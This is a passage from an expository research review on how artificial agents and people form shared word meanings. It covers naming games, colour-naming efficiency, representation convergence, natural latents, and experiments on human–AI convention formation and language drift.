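For every word, an agent stores a typical value μ and a spread σ for each of its sensors, along with a weight for how much that sensor matters. If an item gives the reading x, the word fits it to the degree

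fit = Σ (sensor's share of the total weight) × e^(−|x − μ|/σ)

In the wine data, one agent's word "zapose" came to mean something like "medium sweet". It depended only on residual sugar, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a spread of 1.39. A wine with 13.73 grams is one spread above the typical value, so its fit to the word is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A wine with 5 grams has a fit of about 0.005.

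The speaker prefers words that have succeeded before and that fit the topic much better than anything else in the scene. A word that fits the topic at 0.6 and the next-best item at 0.1 is more useful than one that fits them at 0.9 and 0.8. After a success, both agents adjust the word's typical values to include the new item. They also raise the weights of the sensors that helped single it out and lower the others. Varied scenes narrow a word's meaning here too, because a sensor that helped once by chance loses weight.

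The table shows results for pictures of simple objects, which the agents could measure with up to 20 sensors for properties such as colour, size and position.

| Sensors | Hearer finds the right object | Hearer would have used the same word |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| The same 10 for every agent | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| A different random 10 for each agent | 85.6% | 59.0% |
| All 20, each with its own large constant error | 99.6% | 93.7% |
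| All 20, with large random errors in every game | 87.0% | 46.6% |

Ten sensors were enough when every agent had the same ten, so the loss in the third row comes from the mismatch. Two agents with random sets of ten share five sensors on average. They could probably still communicate because many measurements are correlated. For example, an object with a large area also takes up a large share of the image, so two agents can attach a word to different measurements and still pick out mostly the same objects. Their concepts will then differ for objects that don't follow the correlation.

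Constant errors did no harm because each agent builds its concepts from its own readings. If an agent's thermometer always reads five degrees too high, the agent's typical value for "hot" will also be five degrees higher, and the errors cancel. Random errors don't cancel, since the same object gives a different reading each time.

Hearers also understood many words that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. When the agents' sensors differed, hearers found the right object far more often than they would have chosen the speaker's word for it. In such a population, counting matching labels would underestimate how well the agents communicate.

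Botoko Ekila and colleagues also tested whether words depended on coincidences in the training scenes, where cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. When the researchers swapped the two sets of colours, the success rate stayed at 99.6%. This suggests that the words did not depend on those pairings, but the agents could also have avoided the problem by describing objects by size or position, which the swap did not affect.

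Zhang writes that people can work out what the agents' words mean because each word is linked to the sensor data. In the 2024 experiments, examining these links worked better than watching how agents used a word. One agent used "demoxu" for small spheres 73% of the time, so an observer might have translated it as "small sphere". But the concept behind the word contained only three measures of size, so the word also applied to other objects that took up a similar area. Examining the concept helps only if people can understand the measurements. "Bogezi", a word for credit card transactions, depended on a single number that came from a statistical summary of the data and has no everyday meaning.

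### A hearer that checks the name against what it sees

In the minimal naming game, a hearer stores any name the speaker offers. Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues developed a version in which the hearer first checks how well the name fits its own perception. They call it the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, after a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) applies it to agents that learn their own representations.

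Two agents look at the same object, and each forms its own perception of it. The speaker draws a name at random, with better-fitting names more likely. The hearer already has a name for the object, and it switches to the speaker's name with probability

min(1, P(b | new name) / P(b | current name))

where b is what the hearer perceives, and P(b | name) is how likely it would be to perceive this if the name were right. A name that fits better than the current one always wins. A name that fits a quarter as well wins a quarter of the time. The agents then swap roles, and they also revise their concepts to suit the names they have adopted.

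This rule combines what both agents perceive, although neither has access to the other's perception. If a is what the speaker perceives, an observer who knew both perceptions would believe in each name in proportion to

P(name) × P(a | name) × P(b | name)

The speaker's random choice already accounts for the first two factors, so the Metropolis–Hastings method requires the hearer's acceptance rule to account for the third. The ratio above does this.

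Suppose "ba" fits the speaker's perception four times as well as "ku", while "ku" fits the hearer's three times as well as "ba", and both names were equally likely beforehand. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for "ba", a probability of 57%. The speaker says "ba" 80% of the time and "ku" 20% of the time. A hearer that holds "ba" always accepts "ku", so it switches in 20% of games. A hearer that holds "ku" accepts "ba" a third of the time, so it switches in 80% ÷ 3, or 26.7%, of games. In the long run, the hearer holds "ba" 26.7/(20 + 26.7) of the time, or 57%, which matches the combined probability.

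Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game*, extended the game from two agents to any number. The larger version only approximates the agents' combined belief, but it produced shared names in tests with artificial data and real images. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) tested the rule on people and found that it predicted whether they would accept a name proposed by their partner better than a constant acceptance rate did. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) acknowledges that it is still an open question whether ordinary conversation works this way.

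The game needs joint attention, which means the hearer must know which object the speaker is looking at. If the speaker names a cup while the hearer looks at a spoon, the hearer checks the name against its perception of the spoon and may adopt it for the spoon. In the Talking Heads experiment, the hearer had to work out which object the speaker meant, but here both agents have identified the object before anyone speaks. *Generative Emergent Communication* defends this assumption on the grounds that human infants can share attention before their vocabulary starts to grow rapidly. That makes the game a reasonable model of how a child learns words from a parent, but a less useful one for two programs that exchange only text.

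The calculation also treats the two perceptions as independent evidence. This suits agents with different sensors, but two agents with the same vision network may make the same mistake, and the calculation would then count it twice.

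## When do machine concepts come out the same as human ones?

Machine concepts come closest to human ones when the machines perceive things roughly as people do and have to describe them in a limited number of words, though even then a match isn't guaranteed. Most of the evidence comes from colour, because the World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name the same 330 colour chips. These languages divide the colours differently, but their terms cluster around similar shades more than they would by chance.

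### Agents with human eyesight

In the category game, agents split a range of shades into categories and come to share words for them. *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* adds one human trait to this game, the just noticeable difference. This is the smallest difference in wavelength at which people can tell two hues apart, and it varies along the spectrum. The program never shows agents two shades closer together than this.

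The researchers simulated "worlds" of 50 separate populations with 50 agents each. In the human worlds, agents had the just noticeable difference measured in people. In the neutral worlds, it was the same everywhere, at the human average of 0.0143 on a scale where the whole spectrum has length 1. To compare the populations' colour terms, the researchers used a measure of dispersion that Kay and Regier had devised for real languages:

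D = Σ (over ordered pairs of languages l, l*) Σ (over terms c in l) distance from c to the nearest term in l*

Suppose one population has terms centred at 0.2 and 0.6, and a second has terms centred at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. The first population's terms are 0.05 and 0.1 away from their nearest counterparts, and the second population's are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 away. These distances add up to D = 0.6. D is smaller when the vocabularies are more alike.

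On average, D was about 1.14 times as large in the neutral worlds as in the human ones. Kay and Regier had found the same ratio in the World Color Survey when they compared the real languages with 1,000 data sets in which they had randomly rotated the colour terms.

This is probably because agents need more boundaries where they can see finer differences, so all populations have a reason to put their narrow categories in the same parts of the spectrum. In a neutral world, where no part of the spectrum stands out, each population's categories can end up in different places.

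The agreement with real languages is impressive for a model with only one human feature, but it is less exact than the matching ratios make it look. The ratios were calculated against different baselines, since the simulation used agents with uniform eyesight and Kay and Regier used rotated data. With other population sizes and settings, the results agreed with the survey to within 10%, which is a wide margin for an effect of 14%. D measures only how much populations resemble each other, so a low value doesn't show that the agents' terms fall on the same colours as human terms.

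### Simple vocabularies that still inform

Eyesight alone doesn't explain why languages have so few colour words. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) proposes that languages balance simplicity against accuracy. A single word for all colours would be simple but wouldn't distinguish one from another, while a separate word for each of the 330 chips would be precise but hard to learn and use.

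In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression M of a colour and chooses a word W for it. From the word, a listener tries to work out the colour U. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

Here I(M; W) is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits that words carry about the speaker's impressions. Four words that speakers use equally often, without overlap, have a complexity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A separate word for each of 330 equally common colours would raise the complexity to 8.4 bits. I(W; U) is the accuracy, the number of bits that a word gives the listener about the colour. β sets the weight given to accuracy.

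A listener can't learn more about the colour from a word than the word encodes about the speaker's impression of it, so accuracy never exceeds complexity. When β is 1 or less, F therefore can't fall below zero, and a single word for everything already achieves zero. As β rises above 1, the weighted gain in accuracy from extra words starts to outweigh the added complexity, and the categories split one after another. The best vocabularies for all values of β form a curve that marks the highest accuracy any language can reach at each level of complexity.

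Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted β to each language and compared the language's vocabulary with the best one for that value. They tested the model on languages left out of the fitting. The average shortfall from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier account that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The predicted categories were also closer to the real ones, with an average difference of 0.18 instead of 0.47 on a scale where 0 means identical.

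So a single adjustable number, β, reproduces much of the variation between languages. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) reports that human languages all fall between β = 1 and β = 1.14. The formula does not explain why β is always so low.

### Neural networks near the same limit

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a referential game. The speaker saw one of the 330 colours and sent one of 1,024 symbols, and the listener had to choose between that colour and another. The researchers rewarded the networks only when the listener chose correctly, but the networks' vocabularies came close to the efficiency limit. The vocabularies' complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same as the range for languages in the World Color Survey.

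The networks even gave up some accuracy for simplicity. In one version of the game, the best pair chose correctly 98.8% of the time with a vocabulary of 2.68 bits. The simplest vocabulary the researchers could construct for a perfect score needed 3.75 bits.

When Chaabouni and colleagues let the speaker send blends of symbols during training instead of separate ones, the vocabularies became more complex, and with the smoothest blends they also became less efficient. The researchers conclude that efficient colour naming comes from communicating in discrete words and doesn't depend on human biology.

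That conclusion is reasonable for efficiency but goes too far if it includes the categories themselves. The networks received each colour as a point in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances approximate how different colours look to people. Their input therefore already contained a good deal of information about human vision.

### Efficient vocabularies that no people use

Many efficient colour vocabularies are unlike any human one. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking random colours as the centres of categories. All were close to the efficiency limit, and they tended to be more efficient than human languages. Yet 38% were clearly different from every language in the World Color Survey. A high efficiency score is therefore weak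 evidence that a machine's colour terms match human ones.

A colour vocabulary can be easy to learn without resembling a human one. Human colour categories are largely convex, meaning that any colour between two shades of "blue" is also "blue", and convex categories are easier to learn. But when Carlsson and colleagues divided the colours into equal slices by hue, ignoring lightness, the slices were convex too. Neural networks learned them as well as they learned human categories, although the resulting vocabulary didn't resemble that of any human language and was not especially efficient.

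Combining learning with communication did better. In each generation, a new speaker network learned from 300 colour names produced by its predecessor, then played a communication game with a listener, and finally produced names for the next generation. The researchers also ran learning and communication separately.

| What the networks did | Colour vocabularies that resulted |
|---|---|
| Learned from the previous generation only | Efficient but often too simple, and about 6% had one word for all colours |
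| Communicated only | Informative, but often more complex than any in the survey |
| Both | Efficient, and as complex as human vocabularies |

When the full process started from the efficient vocabularies unlike human ones, their average difference from the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. The process also usually produced human-like vocabularies with three terms, the only size for which the efficiency formula predicts the wrong categories. However, 7% of the four-term vocabularies had a combination of categories that no language in the survey has. Carlsson and colleagues don't know which features of the process matter most. Their networks also received colours in CIELAB.

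### Language models that name colours

Reading a great many colour words doesn't ensure that language models use them as people do. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models to name the 330 survey colours from a list of English terms. They gave the models each colour as red, green and blue values, and also as a coloured square if the model accepts images.

Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English usage in naming colours, while many others used simpler systems. Larger models generally matched English better, but Llama 3.3 70B was a poor match. Two models grouped colours more like other languages in the survey than like English. In Olmo 2, whose training the researchers could follow step by step, most of the improvement came from instruction tuning and very little from the earlier training on text.

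To test whether the models were only repeating English, Imel and Zaslavsky had them pass on invented vocabularies, starting with a random one. A model received some colours as numbers, labelled with made-up words, and then named all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. The prompt called the numbers "features" and didn't mention colour.

After about four generations, the vocabularies were close to the efficiency limit. Gemini's vocabularies covered the full range of complexity found in human languages. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler ones, perhaps because they were worse at learning from many examples at once. With 14 made-up words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and most of the models immediately used only a few broad categories.

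Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories. But the models may also have recognised the colours, because red, green and blue values are common online. All the models had difficulty matching English when the researchers used CIELAB values instead. In another test, Gemini had to name circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It had difficulty when given the two measurements as numbers, but developed compact categories when given pictures. The researchers suggest that the training text had not linked such numbers to anything visible, which implies that it had done so for colours.

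*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models with vision agree well with people on typical colours and much less on others. The models converged on 21 common terms, compared with the 11 basic categories in studies of people. They also gave the same colour different names depending on the object. Changing the language part of a model affected its colour names even when the visual part stayed the same, so matching human names depends on more than shared perception.

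### Larger groups, more similar categories

Two populations can also reach the same categories because their members start with similar ideas. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) tested this in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, using 1,500 unfamiliar shapes, each blending smoothly into the next. The 1,480 participants played in pairs or in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50. In each round, a speaker saw three shapes and typed a label of up to six characters for one of them, and a hearer had to pick out that shape. Both earned 10 cents if the hearer was right and lost 1 cent otherwise.

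The researchers measured how similar two groups' vocabularies were by dividing the number of labels both groups used by the total number of different labels across the two groups. The vocabularies of separate pairs of players were 6% similar, while those of separate groups of 50 reached 50%, as when two groups have three labels each and share two. Pairs that played for longer did not become more similar to other pairs.

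Larger groups end up more alike, even though they produce more labels, because a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occur to many people independently, while thousands of others occur to only a few. In a large group, the popular labels almost always start with enough users to reach a critical mass, which Guilbeault and colleagues set at 25% of the group.

Suppose 40% of people would call a certain shape "crab", and the other 60% are split evenly among 12 rarer labels. In a pair, the first speaker suggests a rare label 60% of the time, and the partner may simply adopt it. In a group of 50, 13 people must choose the same label independently for it to reach 25% of the group. "Crab" reaches that level about 99% of the time, while the chance that any rare label does is about 1 in 100,000.

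To check that popularity mattered, the researchers planted confederates in six groups of 24. The confederates made up 37% of each group and used rare labels, including "sumo" for the shapes that others usually called "crab". "Sumo" won every time, but with more than a third of the players committed to it, nearly any label would probably have won. The test shows that popularity can override how well a label fits, but fit may still explain why so many people thought of "crab" at first.

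All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so they shared many associations. The mechanism makes large groups follow the most common starting preference, whatever it is. Flint and colleagues' large populations of language models were predictable for a similar reason, but they sometimes settled on words that agents on their own had not preferred. Adding more agents should therefore make machine categories more consistent, but it will make them more like human categories only if the agents start with preferences similar to people's and respond to one another much as people do.

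### Do models come to see the world alike?

Models might also arrive at similar concepts without communicating, if learning about the same world leads them to the same internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that this happens as models become more capable, even when their architectures and training data differ. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes their test as measuring whether different models place similar items close together.

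One way to measure this is to list each item's nearest neighbours in two models and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours per picture on average, so an average overlap of two or three would be far above chance. Other measures compare all the distances between items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike by accident. Some measures give higher scores to models with wider layers, even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger models' best score will tend to be higher by chance.

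After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the trend in the global measures largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. It also points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that applying the correction to the best-matching layers can itself remove a global trend. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally.

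Agreement on which concepts are neighbours is useful, but two models that agree on this may still draw a concept's boundary in different places. Both may place "robin" next to "sparrow" and "finch", while only one treats a penguin as close enough to count as the same kind of thing.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models with random settings were more similar to each other than trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from their architecture. Among trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input and was greatest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Models also share training text, which can give them the same errors as well as the same insights.

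*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that matching patterns don't establish what the patterns represent, and that some matches may be spurious correlations. It recommends looking at how models use their representations in tasks. This seems right for shared labels too, because an internal pattern matters to a model's users mainly by affecting which cases the model applies a word to.

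### When translation is guaranteed

Similarity measures describe only the models that researchers test. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask when one agent can be sure that its concept translates into another agent's terms, whatever concepts the other agent uses. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a hidden quantity an agent uses to explain what it observes.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same container of gas, and consider two parts of the gas that are far apart. The theorem has three conditions.

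1. **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts.
2. **Mediation.** Each agent's concept explains everything that connects the two parts. Once Alice knows the temperature, for example, observing one part tells her nothing more about the other.
3. **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the value of Alice's concept. She can measure the temperature in either place.

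If all three conditions hold, Bob's concept determines the value of Alice's. Suppose Bob's concept has a particular value. By mediation, the two parts are then independent. By redundancy, either part alone determines the value of Alice's concept, so the values determined by the two parts always match. Independent quantities can always match only if they don't vary, so Alice's concept has a single value once Bob's is known.

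Without redundancy, there is no such guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of the first part of the gas as his concept, since this trivially explains any connection between the parts. Alice's concept can then be translated into his only if its value can be worked out from the first part. The same argument applies to the second part.

Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. Redundancy looks harder to meet, though they don't rank the conditions, because an exact natural latent requires some quantity that always has the same value whichever part it is computed from. They acknowledge that many situations have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

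Mediation and redundancy can hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

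For a help desk label such as "outage", the two observations could be a customer's message and the server log. If "outage" means that the servers are down, only the log reliably reveals it, whereas if it means that the customer can't use the service, only the message does. Neither concept is redundant across the two observations, so two agents are not guaranteed to share either one, though they might still happen to.

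The theorem also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, which is a strong assumption for a person and a machine with different senses. It guarantees only that the information is there, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. It doesn't solve Quine's problem either, because rabbits and attached rabbit parts each determine the other.

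### From colours to fairness

The evidence that machine concepts match human ones is strongest for perceptual categories, when the machines have something like human senses. Simulated populations developed more similar categories when their agents had human-like eyesight, and colour spaces based on human vision helped neural networks develop human-like terms. Agents with other sensors are less likely to arrive at human categories, and the credit card measurement behind "bogezi" is an example. Even for colour, machines match people better on typical shades than on borderline ones, where a shared boundary matters most.

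The evidence is thinner for common objects. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that people's names for containers and animals also come close to the efficiency limit. Objects often have redundant features, since either the front or the back of a bicycle can reveal what it is. But *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that clusters derived from language models balance compression against lost detail better than human categories do, at every number of clusters tested.

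Part of that result probably comes from the method. The researchers found the models' clusters with an algorithm that looks for groups with little internal variation, and their score appears to reward the same property. The result doesn't contradict the finding that human names are efficient, because the two studies measure efficiency differently. The researchers suggest that human categories are less compressed because they serve flexible thinking. For example, people may group a candle with a torch when the power fails, even if the two have little else in common.

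Some abstract words follow regular patterns across languages. For example, if many tickets are angry complaints, then many tickets are complaints. The same reasoning fails for "an even number of", because adding the calm complaints could make the total odd. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, discuss the proposal that no language has a simple word with a meaning like "an even number of". They explain such patterns by ease of learning and efficient communication, which could also affect machines.

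The evidence that machine concepts match human ones is much weaker for words that express feelings or values. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) found that language models were relatively poor at matching the colours that Japanese participants associated with emotions and with impressions such as "old fashioned". Colour matching is only indirect evidence of what a word means in a model, and the models tested are now old.

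For many value words, people also share no single concept that a model could match. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's work on the English word "fair", which came to mean fairness of procedure and has no equivalent in some other languages. A model trained mostly on English text could use "fair" just as English speakers do and still misrepresent what speakers of those languages think is right.

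## Can people and AI systems settle on shared labels with each other?

People and AI systems can settle on some shared labels, but in most experiments so far, mixed pairs have done worse than two people or two copies of the same model. Even when a person and a model are each good at forming conventions, they can fail together because they tend to describe the same thing differently.

### Ten figures, fifty rounds

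In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. Both players saw the same ten figures. The speaker described one, the hearer tried to pick it out, and both then learned which figure the speaker meant and which one the hearer had chosen. They played 50 rounds, swapping roles after each one, and each figure was the target five times. The 109 participants played with either another person or GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, without being told which. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

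| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first ten rounds | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct by the end | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first ten rounds | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last ten rounds | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Descriptions using only analogies | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Descriptions using only geometry | 12% | 38% | 23% |
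| Descriptions using both | 13% | 57% | 52% |

Pairs of people soon shortened their description of a figure to something like "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 models kept listing shapes and their positions at almost the same length, yet they became nearly perfect at identifying the figures. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved too, but even the fifth time a figure came up, the hearer picked the wrong one about three times in ten.

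Shared training alone can't explain the success of the GPT-5 pairs, since they started at 56%, but it may explain their wording. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a similar game, then compared each agent's descriptions with those of an agent from a different pair that had described the same figure. About 98% of turns contained wording that both agents used, whether or not the two had played together. Among people, about a fifth of turns contained shared wording when the two were partners, and hardly any did when they came from different pairs.

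This measure could hardly have shown a difference for GPT-5, because its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and a turn that long nearly always contains some common phrase. Still, the two studies are consistent if copies of GPT-5 start with similar wording and learn from feedback which figure that wording describes. A person playing with GPT-5 gets the same feedback but starts with different wording.

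### A prompt for shorter messages

Like agents in the minimal naming game, the players tended to keep what had worked. Jones and colleagues found that the players reused more of a description if it had succeeded the last time, except for GPT-5 when it spoke to a person.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove such differences with a new prompt, instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of body parts, and end as just "leaping dancer".

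With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were as short as those between people, and 53% of descriptions used only analogies. GPT-5 also began to reuse descriptions that had succeeded. About 59% of its partners thought it was a person, compared with 12% under the original prompt. Accuracy improved a little, but mixed pairs still made more errors than pairs of people and reused less of each other's wording. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same prompt were brief and highly accurate when paired with each other.

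So neither long messages nor a failure to repeat what worked can be the whole explanation. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret what they see in similar ways. All the figures in the game looked roughly human, and several might look like a dancer. "Leaping dancer" identifies one of them only if both players see the leap in the same figure.

However, the researchers tuned the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, not in games with people. Tuning it based on what human partners misunderstood might have closed more of the gap.

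### Who speaks, and what the model can look back at

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for pairs of models. The speakers described 12 baskets, which are harder than tangrams to describe by analogy. The players could discuss each basket freely, and they kept the same roles for all four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning turned off.

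| Speaker | Hearer | Correct in round 1 | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 90% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85% | −15.3 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

Accuracy fell by about 46 points over the game when GPT-5.2 was the speaker and a person was the hearer. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it added new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked for clarification at first and then gave up. When the person was the speaker, accuracy stayed roughly level, but these pairs needed more words and more turns than any others.

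Researchers from both teams then tried to reconcile their results in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 games between copies of the same model, using baskets as the objects, and varied the prompt. GPT-5.5 still used about 710 words per round when advised to be informative but concise. Explicitly telling it to shorten its descriptions and reuse them cut this by 76%. By the fifth round it used fewer than three words per basket, with labels such as "bunny red eye", and accuracy was 97.5%.

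The prompt therefore explains why some models shorten their labels and others don't. It probably doesn't explain the falling accuracy, because accuracy stayed high under both prompts in the new games. In the first basket study, the model could reread the messages from earlier rounds but could no longer see the pictures. The new version included both the messages and the pictures. That may have stopped the decline, although the researchers had also corrected their program. They did not repeat the test with people.

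Models can also fail with each other. In a small follow-up to the first basket study, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 50% by the last round. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which of them described the baskets. Each combination had at most two runs, so the figures are rough, but they fit Jones and colleagues' view that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair and not to either partner alone.

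### Building a language together

Players in the tangram and basket games could use all of English. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), players used a made-up vocabulary instead. The 27 items to name varied in shape, colour and number, with three options for each. Players first studied random labels, such as "watopo", for 15 of the items. They then used the language for four rounds of 30 games, in which the hearer had to pick the right item out of four. The study compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B agents, and 15 mixed pairs.

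Pairs of people improved from 52% correct to 80%, mostly by replacing the labels they had studied. One pair came to use "pufepufe" for two green shapes, repeating "pufe" to show that there were two. Pairs made up of a person and an AI system reached about 66%.

After accounting for guessing, this result is about as encouraging as the tangram result. Guessing gives 25% accuracy here and 10% with the ten tangram figures. Mixed pairs beat chance by 41 points here and people beat it by 55, a ratio of 0.75. With tangrams, mixed pairs beat chance by 60 points and people by 83, a ratio of 0.72.

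The languages differed more. Pairs of Llama agents used longer labels than people did and often gave several items the same label, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for people. The languages of mixed pairs were closer to the human ones than to the Llama ones in length, variety and number of unique labels. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. Having one human player would, by itself, put the mixed languages only about halfway between the other two.

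The model had an easier task than GPT-5 did, because its prompt described each item in words and numbers, such as "orange" and an amount of 1, instead of showing a picture. As in the minimal naming game, the distinctions to be named were set in advance. The players had to agree on labels for them, but not on what a picture showed, such as whether a figure was leaping.

### Who adapts to whom

People who have to work with a model's descriptions often adapt more than the model does. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 in which one partner told the other where to place patterned pieces. People soon shortened their descriptions to "the checkerboard", while the model kept using "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". The model's program also gave each piece a number, and people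 began to use these numbers after the model had used them, as in "put ID0 on 0,0".

Such a label refers to exactly one piece, so there is no boundary to disagree about, but people must remember which piece has which number. Feedback helped here too, with pairs solving more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could see the other's moves. But accuracy did not improve with practice, and the model sometimes repeated a mistake that its partner had corrected in an earlier puzzle.

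*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 24 rather than pairs. In each of 40 rounds, randomly matched partners each wrote a sentence about the same tangram and earned more if their sentences were similar. The agents ran on a Qwen model. The researchers measured how similar the final sentences were in meaning, with 1 being identical. They also measured whether people had moved towards the agents' initial wording or the agents had moved towards people's.

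| Agents in the group | Similarity at the end | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 3 of 24 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 of 24 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 of 24 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 of 24 | 0.73 | People |

When there were only a few agents, they went along with the people. With more agents, the group split, and with 18 it agreed again, this time settling on the agents' style. Groups led by people described a sitting rabbit, while the group led by agents described triangles and squares. People in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents, even though they had helped write it.

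Each condition seems to have had only one group, so some of the ups and downs could be chance. The paper also reports that the eight agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, but that score adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean equal influence per head. Without the adjustment, agents produced roughly 44% of the early uses of those words while making up a third of the group, which is more than their share but not a majority.

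### When rewards change the language

In these experiments, the model stayed the same and only its prompt changed. Further training can permanently change how a model uses words. If that training rewards only success at a task, the words can lose their human meanings, a problem known as language drift.

As in Lewis's signalling game, every perfect code earns the same reward. If a speaker and a hearer are both learning and both swap "cat" and "dog", they succeed just as often as before, so small accidental changes can build up.

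In 2017, the Facebook researchers kept one of their negotiating bots fixed and mixed further training on human dialogues into the other's practice. In 2019, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied drift with a translation game. One agent translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the English drifted. Rewarding fluent English preserved its grammar, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning, so the researchers also tied each English sentence to a picture of what it described. The combination worked best.

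Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model to be brief but still intelligible to people. At each step, the speaker produced four descriptions of one picture from a set of four, and a hearer model used each description to guess the picture. The training then favoured the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed. Only the speaker learned from these games, while the hearer, already trained on descriptions written by people, stayed fixed.

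In tests with human hearers, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while people's success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. When the researchers rewarded success alone, people understood the speaker even better, but its messages grew 7% longer. When they rewarded brevity alone, accuracy fell almost to chance in tests with another model as the hearer.

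Rewarding success therefore doesn't have to ruin the language. Here, a speaker that swapped "cat" and "dog" would have failed because the hearer couldn't adopt the swap. This is my reading of the set-up, since the study didn't measure drift.

The meanings of the labels also depended on the pictures shown. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites because two of the four pictures contained them. The shorter label worked for that set, but it might fail in another.

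Kouwenhoven and colleagues see a similar process when developers train models on text that other models wrote. Over several generations of this training, the models' output can decay into nonsense, which they interpret as language adapting to the preferences of models instead of people. They recommend including people in training and rewarding models for communicating successfully with them.

### People who keep to their own words

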